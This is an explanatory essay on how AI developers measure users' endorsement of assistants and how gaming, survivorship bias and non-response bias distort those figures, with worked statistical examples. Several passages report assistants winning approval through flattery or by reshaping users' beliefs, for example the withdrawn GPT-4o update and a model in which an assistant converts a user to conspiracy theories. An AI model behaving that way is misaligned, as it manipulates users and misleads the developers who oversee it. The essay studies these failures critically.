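# Gaming and selection bias when an AI assistant measures its own users' endorsement

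## What it means to measure users' endorsement of an assistant

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. The companies that build assistants collect users' opinions through buttons under the answers, surveys and interviews. A rating is any recorded response a user gives about the assistant. Developers usually want to learn from ratings whether users endorse the assistant, meaning that they approve of its effect on them. Reflective endorsement is a stricter standard, which requires that this approval hold up when the user is informed, has had time to think and is not under the assistant's influence. A company can collect millions of ratings and still know little about either kind of endorsement.

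Developers have practical reasons to measure endorsement. People consult assistants about their health, marriages and jobs, and developers can see from a conversation log what users asked for, but seldom what happened to them afterwards. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for building a tool that interviews users. Its earlier research could show what people used Claude for, but far less about how Claude's outputs affected them. Some of the aims that developers set themselves also depend on the user's own judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the same help could be a loss for someone who makes the same request while trying to become a programmer.

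### Use, liking and endorsement

Use is the easiest substitute for endorsement to measure, because every product logs it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, while the guest may be hoping that the host moves it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, the host's inference would probably be right. Use is sometimes good evidence of what people want, but usage logs don't show when it is.

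A thumbs-up is better evidence than a click because the user has expressed an opinion, but that opinion may cover only the last few minutes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated up or down, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, for instance, Claude confirmed a fantasy of persecution or scripted every message in a romance. Users gave these potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was still above average when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the transcript showed distorted value judgements or actions, and users in those conversations often expressed regret.

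The comparison has limits, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, the pattern makes sense, because regret can lower a rating only if the user feels it before rating the conversation. If a user gives a thumbs-up and regrets a message a week later, the thumbs-up stays in the data. A user who never discovers that a belief was false won't regret it at all.

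### The instruments

Users can rate a reply with one tap on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and most who do are pleased. In a sample of roughly 60,000 rated ChatGPT replies that OpenAI drew from the year to June 2025, 86 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two answers to the same request and picks one. The result is relative, so a user who thinks both answers are bad for him can still only prefer one of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists both instruments, along with usage patterns, among the things the company examines in A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions of a product.

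An in-product survey can include questions about the assistant as a whole, not just a single reply. It usually offers fixed answers, and these limit what users can report. In August 2025, ChatGPT began showing people in long sessions a message suggesting a break, with two buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI does not present this as a survey, and it would work poorly as one because users who found the reminder annoying have no button to say so.

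Interviews let people answer in their own words, and an AI model can now conduct more of them than any human staff could. With Anthropic's tool, researchers set a study's goals, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to revise. Claude then interviews people, choosing follow-up questions as it goes, and the tool sorts the replies into themes for the researchers to check. Almost 81,000 people took part in one project.

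A company can measure return rates without asking users anything. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and says the company pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This is better than counting minutes, but coming back is still a form of use, and people can keep coming back to something they don't endorse using.

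Developers can also infer satisfaction from what the user types next. A second model, a classifier, uses that message to predict whether the previous reply satisfied the user. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier given only the conversation and the reply detected satisfaction with about 75 per cent accuracy, and adding the user's next message raised this to about 95 per cent. The gain was much smaller with ordinary users of a deployed system, who did not have to explain what was wrong with a bad reply. There, a related accuracy score, balanced F1, rose from 64.8 to 71.2. Another classifier, in *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024), was 73 per cent accurate at sorting people's follow-up queries to Cue:, Naver's search assistant. The instructions for a classifier can be very short. A published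 example in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tells the model to read a conversation and answer only "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "neutral".

OpenAI used a classifier of this kind to sort users' follow-up messages into Good, Bad and Unknown in a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. It has not disclosed the classifier's prompt. Good messages were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by the following summer, so people appear to like the product increasingly.

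OpenAI checked its classifier against human annotators' labels for 149 messages, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.20, and the classifier agreed with their most common label at 0.14. OpenAI also compared the classifier with thumbs ratings. After a thumbs-up, it was 9.5 times more likely to label the next message Good than Bad, but after a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely. The classifier seems to detect approval fairly well but miss much of the disapproval, so the rising ratio is weak evidence on its own. The ratio also varied by topic. Self-expression had the highest, at more than seven, and technical help had one of the lowest, at 2.7. The assistant may simply be better at self-expression conversations than at technical help, but users can also see when a technical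 fix has failed, and they have no such test for a comforting reply.

### What developers do with the answers

A developer can publish the figure as evidence that its product is good for people, or use it to decide whether to launch a new version. The developer can also use the figure in training as a reward signal, which is a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

People who choose what to publish are under pressure to prefer favorable surveys, so these are more likely to appear than unfavorable ones, but publication doesn't change the assistant itself. A launch decision does change what users get, but only by selecting from the few versions that engineers have already built. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because users who had tried it responded positively, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

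The pressure is strongest in training. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them with its reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats over many prompts. If users' approval is part of the score, training strengthens whatever raises approval. That includes clearer explanations and working code. It also includes flattery, and advice that leaves the user easier to please, even if no engineer thought of either.

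Strong optimization pressure does not always produce a bad result. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts, with a model's help, to draw out replies that take over the user's judgement. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt and selected among them with a preference model, a model trained to predict which reply people would favour. Selecting harder did not much change the share of replies that took over the user's judgement. But Anthropic had trained the preference model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the test does not show what would happen if raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the only reward.

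### From one user's view to the published figure

Suppose a man spends his evenings talking to an assistant about a quarrel with his brother. The assistant takes his side, and after some weeks he stops speaking to his brother. If he looked back a year later, knowing his brother's account, he would say the assistant had harmed him.

Suppose a man has talked to an assistant about his brother, and the developer then sends out a survey. It reaches him because he still uses the product, but misses a woman who had a similar experience and deleted the app. He answers because he likes the assistant, while a less enthusiastic user closes the window. The question appears just after a sympathetic reply and offers only "yes" or "no". He taps "yes" and means it, because he now sees his brother as the assistant described him. The developer adds his answer to the others and publishes the percentage, without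 anyone having lied.

His answer had three sources of error: who was counted, how the developer elicited the answer, and how the assistant changed the person before asking. An example with invented numbers shows how these errors add up.

| Share who approve | Example |
|---|---|
| Of those who answered, as recorded | 85% |
| Of those who answered, given a neutral question, the facts and time to think | 78% |
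| Of those who answered, if also free of the assistant's influence | 70% |
| Of everyone who started using the assistant, under the same conditions | 55% |

Elicitation accounts for 7 points of the 30-point gap, influence for 8 and the choice of people for 15, but the developer sees only the 85 per cent figure. The size of each part depends somewhat on the order in which one removes them, since the assistant may have more influence over the people who stay, but the total stays the same. Some parts could also lower the figure. Sharma and colleagues warn, for example, that thumbs data may over-represent problematic conversations.

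Better sampling can reduce the error in who is counted, but the effect of how users are asked is harder to remove because no way of asking is entirely neutral. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) lists this effect among the main obstacles to learning users' preferences. Even a perfectly accurate survey would not settle what to count, because an assistant can influence what its users want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well, and Alice ends up eating badly and "truly satisfied". She would be reporting her satisfaction accurately, even though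 her earlier self would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues make the point formally by letting the function that scores the assistant's actions change with the person's state of mind. In their example, the assistant can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then scores each later exposure at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, *H* steps of exposure total −100 + 100(*H* − 1), which is positive when *H* is greater than 2. An assistant that maximises the sum of these scores will therefore convert him.

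Counting only the person's original view does not solve the problem. If Bob had started as a believer, that rule would have the assistant keep feeding him conspiracies. It would also discount the new view of anyone who had learned something true and changed his mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's successive views should count, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the assistant should do nothing. Reflective endorsement is one such choice. It lets people change their minds through an assistant, provided that the new view survives information, time and distance. It is also hard to observe, and there may be no clear fact about what somebody who has talked to an assistant every day for years would think without it.

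### Goodhart's law and gaming without intent

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, states that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until schools start teaching to the exam. With assistants, gaming means raising measured approval without raising the endorsement behind it, which can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

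Chance alone can inflate the score of the version a team chooses to launch. Suppose a team tests ten versions of an assistant, that 70 per cent of users truly endorse each one, and that every survey has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 73 on average, and the best of a hundred would score about 75. The team may launch the winner and report its inflated score in good faith. It could detect this error by surveying a fresh sample of the winner's users, but a second survey wouldn't reveal that a version had won by flattering people, because it would flatter the new sample too.

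Kleinberg and colleagues go further and model a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off, but which can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, which sometimes moves on to the next item automatically, and a reflective side, whose preferences count as the user's own. To use invented numbers again, suppose each item takes time that would be worth 1 to the user elsewhere, and is worth 1.5 to him until he has had enough and nothing after that. On average, he has had enough after 10 items, and his impulsive side, which has a 50% chance of taking over after each item, keeps him for one more. He consumes 11 items, for a net benefit of 15 − 11 = 4.

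Now suppose the platform changes its content and sessions lengthen to 14 items. Perhaps the content got better, so that he wants 13 items and still overstays by one. His net benefit is then 19.5 − 14 = 5.5. Or perhaps the content became more compulsive, so that his impulsive side takes control 80 per cent of the time and he overstays by four. His net benefit then falls to 15 − 14 = 1. Both changes would look equally good in an A/B test that measured only session length. To tell them apart, the platform needs evidence besides the number it is trying to raise, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount can help.

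## People who stopped using the product and are not asked

A survey can supply some of that other evidence, because it records what people think instead of timing them. But a survey that appears inside the app, or goes only to active accounts, reaches only retained users, the people still using the product at that point. Treating their answers as the view of everyone who started using it is called survivorship bias.

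### How departures raise the score

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who start using an assistant, 600 endorse it and 400 don't. Six months later, 80 per cent of the 600 still use it, but only 30 per cent of the 400 do. That leaves 480 users who endorse the assistant and 120 who don't. If all of them answer a survey truthfully, the developer measures 80 per cent endorsement, although the figure for everyone who started is 60 per cent.

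Then half of the 120 dissatisfied users also stop using the assistant. The next survey reaches 540 people, the same 480 endorse the assistant, and the score rises to 89 per cent.

| | Started | Retained at first survey | Retained at second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the assistant | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Do not endorse it | 400 | 120 | 60 |
| Share who endorse | 60% | 80% | 89% |

If a team releases a chattier version of its assistant and users who were already unhappy leave because of the change, the endorsement score could rise nine points between surveys even though nobody came to like the assistant better. The release would have caused the rise, but the team could easily mistake it for an improvement in users' opinions. A team that keeps every change that raises its score will keep some of them because they drove unhappy people away. An A/B test doesn't prevent this if the developer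 surveys only the people still using each version.

The size of the error depends on how much likelier endorsers are to stay than everyone else. This is easiest to see in odds. The starters endorse the assistant by 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. Endorsers stay at a rate of 80 per cent and the rest at 30 per cent, a ratio of 2.67, and

odds among retained users = odds among starters × (retention of endorsers ÷ retention of the rest).

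That gives 1.5 × 2.67 = 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. By the second survey, retention among the rest has fallen to 15 per cent, so the ratio is 5.33 and the odds are 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. The formula does not include the total number of departures, so a product could lose nine-tenths of its users without bias if both groups left at the same rate. But if it lost only 150 of the 1,000, all dissatisfied, the survey would give 71 per cent instead of 60.

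### Bounds when the leavers' views are unknown

A developer that knows nothing about the 400 people who left can still calculate the range in which the overall endorsement rate must lie. Among all 1,000 people who started using the assistant, the rate is 48 per cent (480 people) if none of those who left endorse it and 88 per cent (880 people) if all of them do. Statisticians call these figures worst-case bounds. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) note in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* that the bounds cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

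The gap between the bounds equals the share of people missing multiplied by the range of possible answers. On a five-point rating scale with 40 per cent missing, the average could lie within a band 1.6 points wide. Surveying more retained users doesn't narrow this band, because it reduces sampling error but provides no information about people who left.

The lower bound would be harder to game than the headline score. When the extra 60 dissatisfied users left, the headline score rose from 80 to 89 per cent and the upper bound rose from 88 to 94, but the lower bound stayed at 48 because the same 480 people still endorsed the product. A developer that reported the number of endorsing users per 100 people who started using the product could not raise the figure by losing unhappy people. However, the figure would be a poor estimate of endorsement, since it treats everyone who left as dissatisfied.

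Real products may lose far more than 40 per cent of their customers. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* describes a working paper by Mark Egan and three colleagues, which has not been peer reviewed. They studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026, and estimate that the four companies keep between 20 and 45 per cent of their paying consumers for a year. If 80 per cent of the remaining customers endorsed the product, the bounds for everyone who had been paying a year earlier would be 36 to 91 per cent at the higher retention rate, and 16 to 96 per cent at the lower. Some who stopped paying must have moved to a free plan, so the share who stopped paying is higher than the share who stopped using the product.

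### Asking the people who left

The obvious remedy is to survey the people who left as well. In the example, 120 of the 400 leavers endorse the assistant, so a random sample of them would show about 30 per cent endorsement. Weighting each group by its size gives the true figure of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 per cent.

The sample can be small. In a product with millions of leavers in the same proportions, a random sample of 100 who all answered would estimate the overall figure to within about 4 points either way. But the developer has to choose them at random and then work to get their answers. If it emails every leaver and counts whoever replies, it may hear mainly from people with a grievance or a fond memory. Coppock and colleagues trace the method to Hansen and Hurwitz, who in 1946 proposed following up a cheap survey with an expensive effort to interview a random subsample of the people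 who had not replied.

Some leavers will not respond even to a determined effort to reach them, and Coppock and colleagues show how to apply worst-case bounds to just those people. Suppose the developer samples 100 leavers, 60 answer and 18 of them endorse the assistant. Endorsement among the sampled leavers then lies between 18 per cent, if none of the 40 who did not answer endorse it, and 58 per cent, if all of them do. For all starters the range is 55 to 71 per cent, compared with 48 to 88 before the developer surveyed any leavers.

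A developer can narrow the range further by assuming, for example, that three-quarters of the silent 40 resemble the leavers who answered, and assigning the most extreme views possible only to the remaining quarter. The range is then 59 to 63 per cent. Coppock and colleagues recommend varying the assumed fraction to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

The method also assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given in the original survey. Coppock and colleagues warn that this can fail if the follow-up uses a different medium, pays people to answer or comes much later. The delay is a particular problem with former users of an assistant, because someone who has been away for three months has had time to think and is less under the assistant's influence. Her answer is closer to reflective endorsement than that of someone who used it this morning. Combining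 the two kinds of answers corrects for the missing people but mixes opinions formed under different conditions.

A developer that cannot reach the people who left may still have their conversations. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses a language model's assessments of such records to narrow the bounds. The model's assessments of satisfaction need not be accurate, as long as its errors follow the same pattern for people whose opinions are missing as for people whose opinions are known. For example, suppose a model labels as positive the transcripts of 80 per cent of retained users who endorse the assistant, 40 per cent of retained users who don't, and 52 per cent of leavers. If *q* is the share of leavers who endorse the assistant, then 0.80*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) = 0.52, so *q* is 0.30 and the overall figure is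 again 60 per cent.

With a longer rating scale, a crude label like this usually leaves a range of possible answers. In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, Chen and colleagues obtained ranges about 89 per cent narrower than those without the model's help. They studied customers who had not given a rating, and the assumption is riskier for people who have stopped using a product. The model may label a conversation positive when it ends with the job done, but finishing the job also makes users less likely to come back, whatever they think of the assistant. The transcript will also not show regret that set in after the last conversation.

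### Following everyone who started

A developer can avoid searching for leavers by fixing its list of people at the start. It draws a random sample of everyone who started using the product in, say, the first week of March, and surveys the whole sample after 30, 90 and 180 days, including anyone who has left. Of 200 people sampled from the 1,000 in the example, about 120 would still be users at 180 days and 80 would have left. The assistant would be endorsed by 96 of the users and 24 of the leavers, or 60 per cent of the sample. If more dissatisfied users left the next day, they would still be on the list, so the figure would not change.

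In *Selection Bias in Students' Evaluation of Teaching*, Wolbring and Treischl (2015) recommend that universities survey first-year students and follow them over time, instead of surveying graduates. If graduates were more satisfied or motivated than the students who dropped out, surveying only graduates will make the university look better than it is.

To survey people who have stopped using an assistant, the developer needs an email address or phone number that still works after they delete the app, and permission to use it. It can't follow people who tried the product without an account. It must also word its questions so that someone who used the assistant twice can answer them. When it compares two versions, it should compare people who started equally long ago, because unhappy users who started last week have had little time to leave.

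### Evidence from chatbots and classrooms

An early study of a therapy chatbot shows how large the missing group can be. The Woebot app guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in short daily conversations, using scripted messages. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) measured users' bond with Woebot by putting its name in place of "therapist" in a standard questionnaire. Users rated statements such as "I believe Woebot likes me." The average score was 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 in a study of individual therapy and 3.8 in a study of group therapy. Darcy and colleagues, who all worked for the company that made Woebot, concluded that the result challenged the idea that software cannot form a therapeutic bond.

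The score came from 36,070 of the 177,212 people who registered during the study periods. Woebot asked the questions in the app three to five days after registration, so anyone who had already stopped opening it could not answer. Others saw the questions and skipped them. Darcy and colleagues do not say how many of the missing 141,142 had left and how many declined. Depending on how the missing users would have answered, the average for everyone who registered could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.8, nearly the whole scale.

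Those bounds are extreme, and the comparison did not favour Woebot in every respect. The therapy patients answered after two to eight weeks, so they had more time to drop out. Darcy and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct comparison group and that the developer had run the study, but their list of limitations doesn't mention the four-fifths of registered users whose answers they lacked.

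Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) followed users of another therapy app for a few more days. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, they gave the same questionnaire to 1,205 users, and 226 of them completed it again three days later. The average score rose. People may have grown closer to the chatbot, or the less attached ones may have been the first to stop answering. Comparing the 226 people's second scores with their own first scores, rather than with the average of all 1,205, would show which.

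University course evaluations give a better idea of the size of such errors, because universities keep records on students who don't answer. Goos and Salomons (2016), in *Measuring teaching quality in higher education*, studied 28,240 students and 3,329 courses at a large European university, where the average response rate per course was 45 per cent. Surveys about second-semester courses went out over the summer break, and fewer students answered them. If students like courses equally well in both semesters, this difference in response helps a statistical model estimate how the students who didn't answer would have scored their courses.

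The published averages were 0.13 points too high on a six-point scale. Courses differed little from one another, so this error was 28 per cent of a standard deviation between them. Correcting it moved courses in the lowest quarter for response rate down an average of 111 places in the ranking. The estimate comes from one university and relies on the semester assumption and on assumptions about how unobserved differences between students are distributed.

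Goos and Salomons attribute 63 per cent of the bias to traits that the university had not recorded, which might include motivation. Grades and other recorded traits explained the rest. If assistants follow the same pattern, most of the error would remain after a developer weighted its survey of retained users to match the age, country and subscription plan of everyone who started.

The university invited only students who had taken the exam, so someone who dropped the course in the third week received no survey. The 0.13 points therefore measure non-response bias among those who stayed and exclude any survivorship bias. Wolbring and Treischl came closer to measuring the effect of departures by surveying classes at two points in the term. About a third of the students were absent when the regular evaluation took place, partly because of course quality. Adjusting for this changed the ranking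 of courses substantially but did not change average ratings much, so survivorship bias may be modest even when a third of the people are missing. I expect opinion to have more influence on who stops using an assistant, though, because deleting an app has milder consequences than missing a class.

### A survey that reached non-users

A developer can also survey people beyond its own users. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record, an online survey that the polling company YouGov carried out between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It covered 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, with responses weighted to match the census. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews had covered only Claude users, and Anthropic describes the Public Record as its first survey of the general public.

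The survey asked about people's hopes and worries about AI in general, not whether they endorsed a particular assistant. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of people who don't use AI at all. Cognitive dependency, the fear that people will become unable to think for themselves, worried 46 per cent of daily work users and 62 per cent of those who never use AI at work.

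These figures don't show that using AI calms people's fears, because they could look the same if use had no effect. If 54 of 100 daily users and 70 of 100 non-users worry about their jobs, perhaps 70 people in each group worried at first, and 16 of the users stopped worrying once they had some experience. Or perhaps 54 of the future users and 70 of the others worried from the start, and nobody changed their mind. A user who becomes worried and quits also lowers the users' figure and raises the non-users' figure, which is survivorship bias again.

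Anthropic says the job-loss gap has "many possible explanations" and describes two, both effects of using AI. Experience may give people skills that make AI less threatening, or it may show them AI's limits. Selection is at least as plausible. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans who don't use chatbots why not, 83 per cent cited a lack of interest, 79 per cent concern about their personal information and 76 per cent distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. People can hold all of these views before trying a chatbot. Anthropic itself favours selection when explaining why the 6 per cent of Americans who use AI daily both at work and at home worry less than the public about every harm on the list. It says this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

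About a fifth of the people who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Anthropic concludes that dependency is mostly an anticipatory fear. But worried people may have kept their use low on purpose, or heavy users may have stopped minding their reliance as it grew. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they started using AI, and keep questioning those who stopped.

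### People who leave for other reasons

People also leave because the price went up, because they finished the thesis they wanted help with, or because a rival released a better model. Egan and his colleagues found that switching between paid services increased around major model releases. If departures have little to do with endorsement, survivorship bias could be small, and it could even lower measured endorsement instead of raising it. The example of the 1,000 starters shows when this would happen.

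| Who leaves | Endorsers who stay (of 600) | Others who stay (of 400) | Survey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dissatisfied users, as before | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| The same people, then a third of each remaining group over price | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| Both groups at the same rate | 360 | 240 | 60% |
| Mostly endorsers who have finished their task | 240 | 240 | 50% |

A price rise that drives out a third of each group leaves the score at 80 per cent. Even if a developer shows that many users left over price, those departures don't cancel the effect of dissatisfied users leaving. The bias disappears only if endorsers and others leave at the same overall rate. It reverses if endorsers leave faster, as might happen with an assistant for job hunters, since people stop using it once it has helped them find work. Habit or an employer's orders can also keep people using an assistant they don't endorse.

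Findings on why people leave are mixed. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) links satisfaction to a weaker intention to stop using AI, and anxiety to a stronger one. In a Taiwanese government phone survey from May 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch* (2026), about three-quarters of people on free plans said they would move to another free service if quality fell. Both results concern intentions. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined logs and found that errors did not make students leave. One student continued through 141 turns of errors, and students who used ChatGPT to write code were especially likely to continue. This persistence shows that the students still had work to finish, but it is little evidence of whether they approved of the assistant's effect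 on them.

Some people leave because of that effect. In a survey by TechRadar's parent company, described in TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, respondents gave worry about becoming too dependent as one reason for avoiding AI. Others leave because they object to the company. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295 per cent after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, according to *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, an article in Alberto's AI newsletter. Many of those people may have been happy with what the assistant did for them.

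A cancellation form is a poor way to tell these people apart. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* relays the story of Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore who was frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and its meandering replies. He cancelled when he learned that OpenAI's president had donated to a political committee supporting Donald Trump. The form asked what the company could have done to keep him, and he answered, "Don't support the fascist regime." His answer didn't mention his complaints about the product or any good it had done him. A developer that wants to know whether people who leave endorse its assistant has to ask them that directly, and ask separately why they left.

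## Users who are asked and do not answer

Even if a developer asked everyone who ever used its assistant, including people who left, most of them would probably not answer. If the people who answer hold different views from those who don't, the result will be wrong. Statisticians call this non-response bias. It can occur alongside survivorship bias, and thumbs ratings are especially prone to it because most users ignore the buttons most of the time.

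Developers seldom publish the share of replies that users rate. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers, through about 36,000 turns of conversation over nine weeks. Every reply had thumbs buttons, but these produced far less data than analysing the sentiment of users' messages. That analysis classed about 70 turns (0.2 per cent) as extremely negative and about 10 (0.03 per cent) as extremely positive. By contrast, ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are mostly positive, with about six thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. The products and their users differ, so this comparison is weak evidence, but the users who type angry messages may not be the ones who rate replies.

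Sharma and colleagues warn that Claude's thumbs data may over-represent both problematic and notably helpful conversations. Someone who finds the assistant mildly useful, or mildly bad for her, has little reason to press either button. The score could then be too high or too low, depending on which extreme is more likely to respond. Some users also stay silent for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the assistant. *Feedback by Design* (2026) criticises researchers for treating feedback as a supply of labels without asking why users so rarely give it in detail, and examines the interface as a possible partial explanation.

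### Why a million answers can be worth 400

A developer with a million ratings may feel that it can ignore such worries. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that shows why it can't:

error = correlation between answering and opinion × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × spread of opinion.

The error is the average opinion of those who answered minus the average opinion of everyone, and *f* is the share who answered. The spread is the standard deviation of opinion, which for a yes-or-no question is 0.5 when people split evenly and 0.4 when 80 per cent say yes. The correlation is between each person's opinion and whether they answered (1 if they did, 0 if they did not), across the whole population.

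The formula follows from a few lines of algebra. Let *R* be 1 if a person answered and 0 if not, and let *G* be the person's opinion. The average of *R* is *f*, so the average opinion among those who answered is the average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting the average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation of *R* and *G* multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula. It holds exactly however the developer collected the answers, provided that people report their opinions accurately.

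Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, half of them endorse it, and 1 million answer a survey. The share who answer is 0.01, so the middle term is about 9.95. With a correlation of only 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has the same typical error (0.5/√400). The usual margin of error for a million answers is about 0.1 point, so the developer would report 52.5 per cent endorsement, give or take 0.1, when the true figure was 50.

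If 100 million users are asked and half of them endorse the assistant, a response rate of 1.05 per cent among endorsers and 0.95 per cent among everyone else gives 525,000 favourable answers and 475,000 unfavourable ones. That difference in response rates would be hard to notice, and the correlation between endorsing and answering is only 0.005. If endorsers were twice as likely to answer as the rest, with the same total number of answers, the survey would show 67 per cent endorsement, and the correlation would still be only about 0.03.

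Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't correct the bias. If ten times as many people respond, 10.5 per cent of endorsers and 9.5 per cent of the rest, measured endorsement is still 52.5 per cent. The middle term of the formula shrinks, but the correlation grows enough to cancel this out. Only the margin of error improves, to about 0.03 points, which makes the developer more confident in the same wrong number.

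His own example is the 2016 American presidential election. In a large pre-election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, explains why people find this hard to believe. A sample that covered 99 per cent of a population would have almost no error even if its selection were somewhat biased, so people naturally think that each step towards 99 per cent brings the estimate closer to the truth. Thumbs ratings cover far less than 99 per cent of the population they are meant to represent.

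### Three surveys of the same fact

A developer can't normally use Meng's formula to calculate its own error, because it would need to know what the users who didn't answer think. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was a rare case in which researchers could check survey answers against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of adults who had received a first dose.

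| Survey | Approximate number of answers | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

The Facebook survey was at one point no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. It could invite only active Facebook users, so non-response did not cause all of its errors. Axios-Ipsos, by contrast, used a panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. A small sample did not guarantee accuracy, though, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure.

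A score that is too high may also be unreliable for showing whether users' opinions are improving. In the vaccine surveys, the errors were only a few points in January but grew through the spring, so both large surveys exaggerated how quickly vaccination was rising. This could have happened even if people's habits of answering surveys stayed the same. At first, eligibility rules largely decided who got a vaccine. Later the choice depended more on personal attitudes, and if these also affected who answered surveys, the same habits would have produced a larger error.

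Sharma and colleagues used thumbs data to study trends over time because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. To measure uncertainty, they drew 500 random resamples from each period's rated conversations. Resampling estimates how much the figures could vary by chance, but it can't detect a change in which conversations users choose to rate.

### Counting silence

Silence can be a clue to what people think. On eBay, the usual score for a seller is the share of ratings that are positive, which leaves out buyers who gave no rating. In a 2015 working paper, the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, and called the result "effective percent positive". Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* summarises the paper.

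Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales. The first has 78 positive ratings, 2 negative ones and 20 silent buyers, and the second has 40 positive ratings and 60 silent buyers. On the usual score, which is the percentage of ratings that are positive, the second seller leads by 100 to 97.5. On the new measure, which is the percentage of all sales that received a positive rating, the first leads by 78 to 40. If disappointed buyers tend to say nothing instead of complaining, the new measure will be the better guide.

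Nosko and Tadelis tested the idea by changing eBay's search rankings so that some buyers were more likely to see sellers who scored well on the new measure. These buyers were significantly more likely than a control group to buy on eBay again. The measure evidently reflected something about sellers that mattered to buyers, although buying again does not prove approval.

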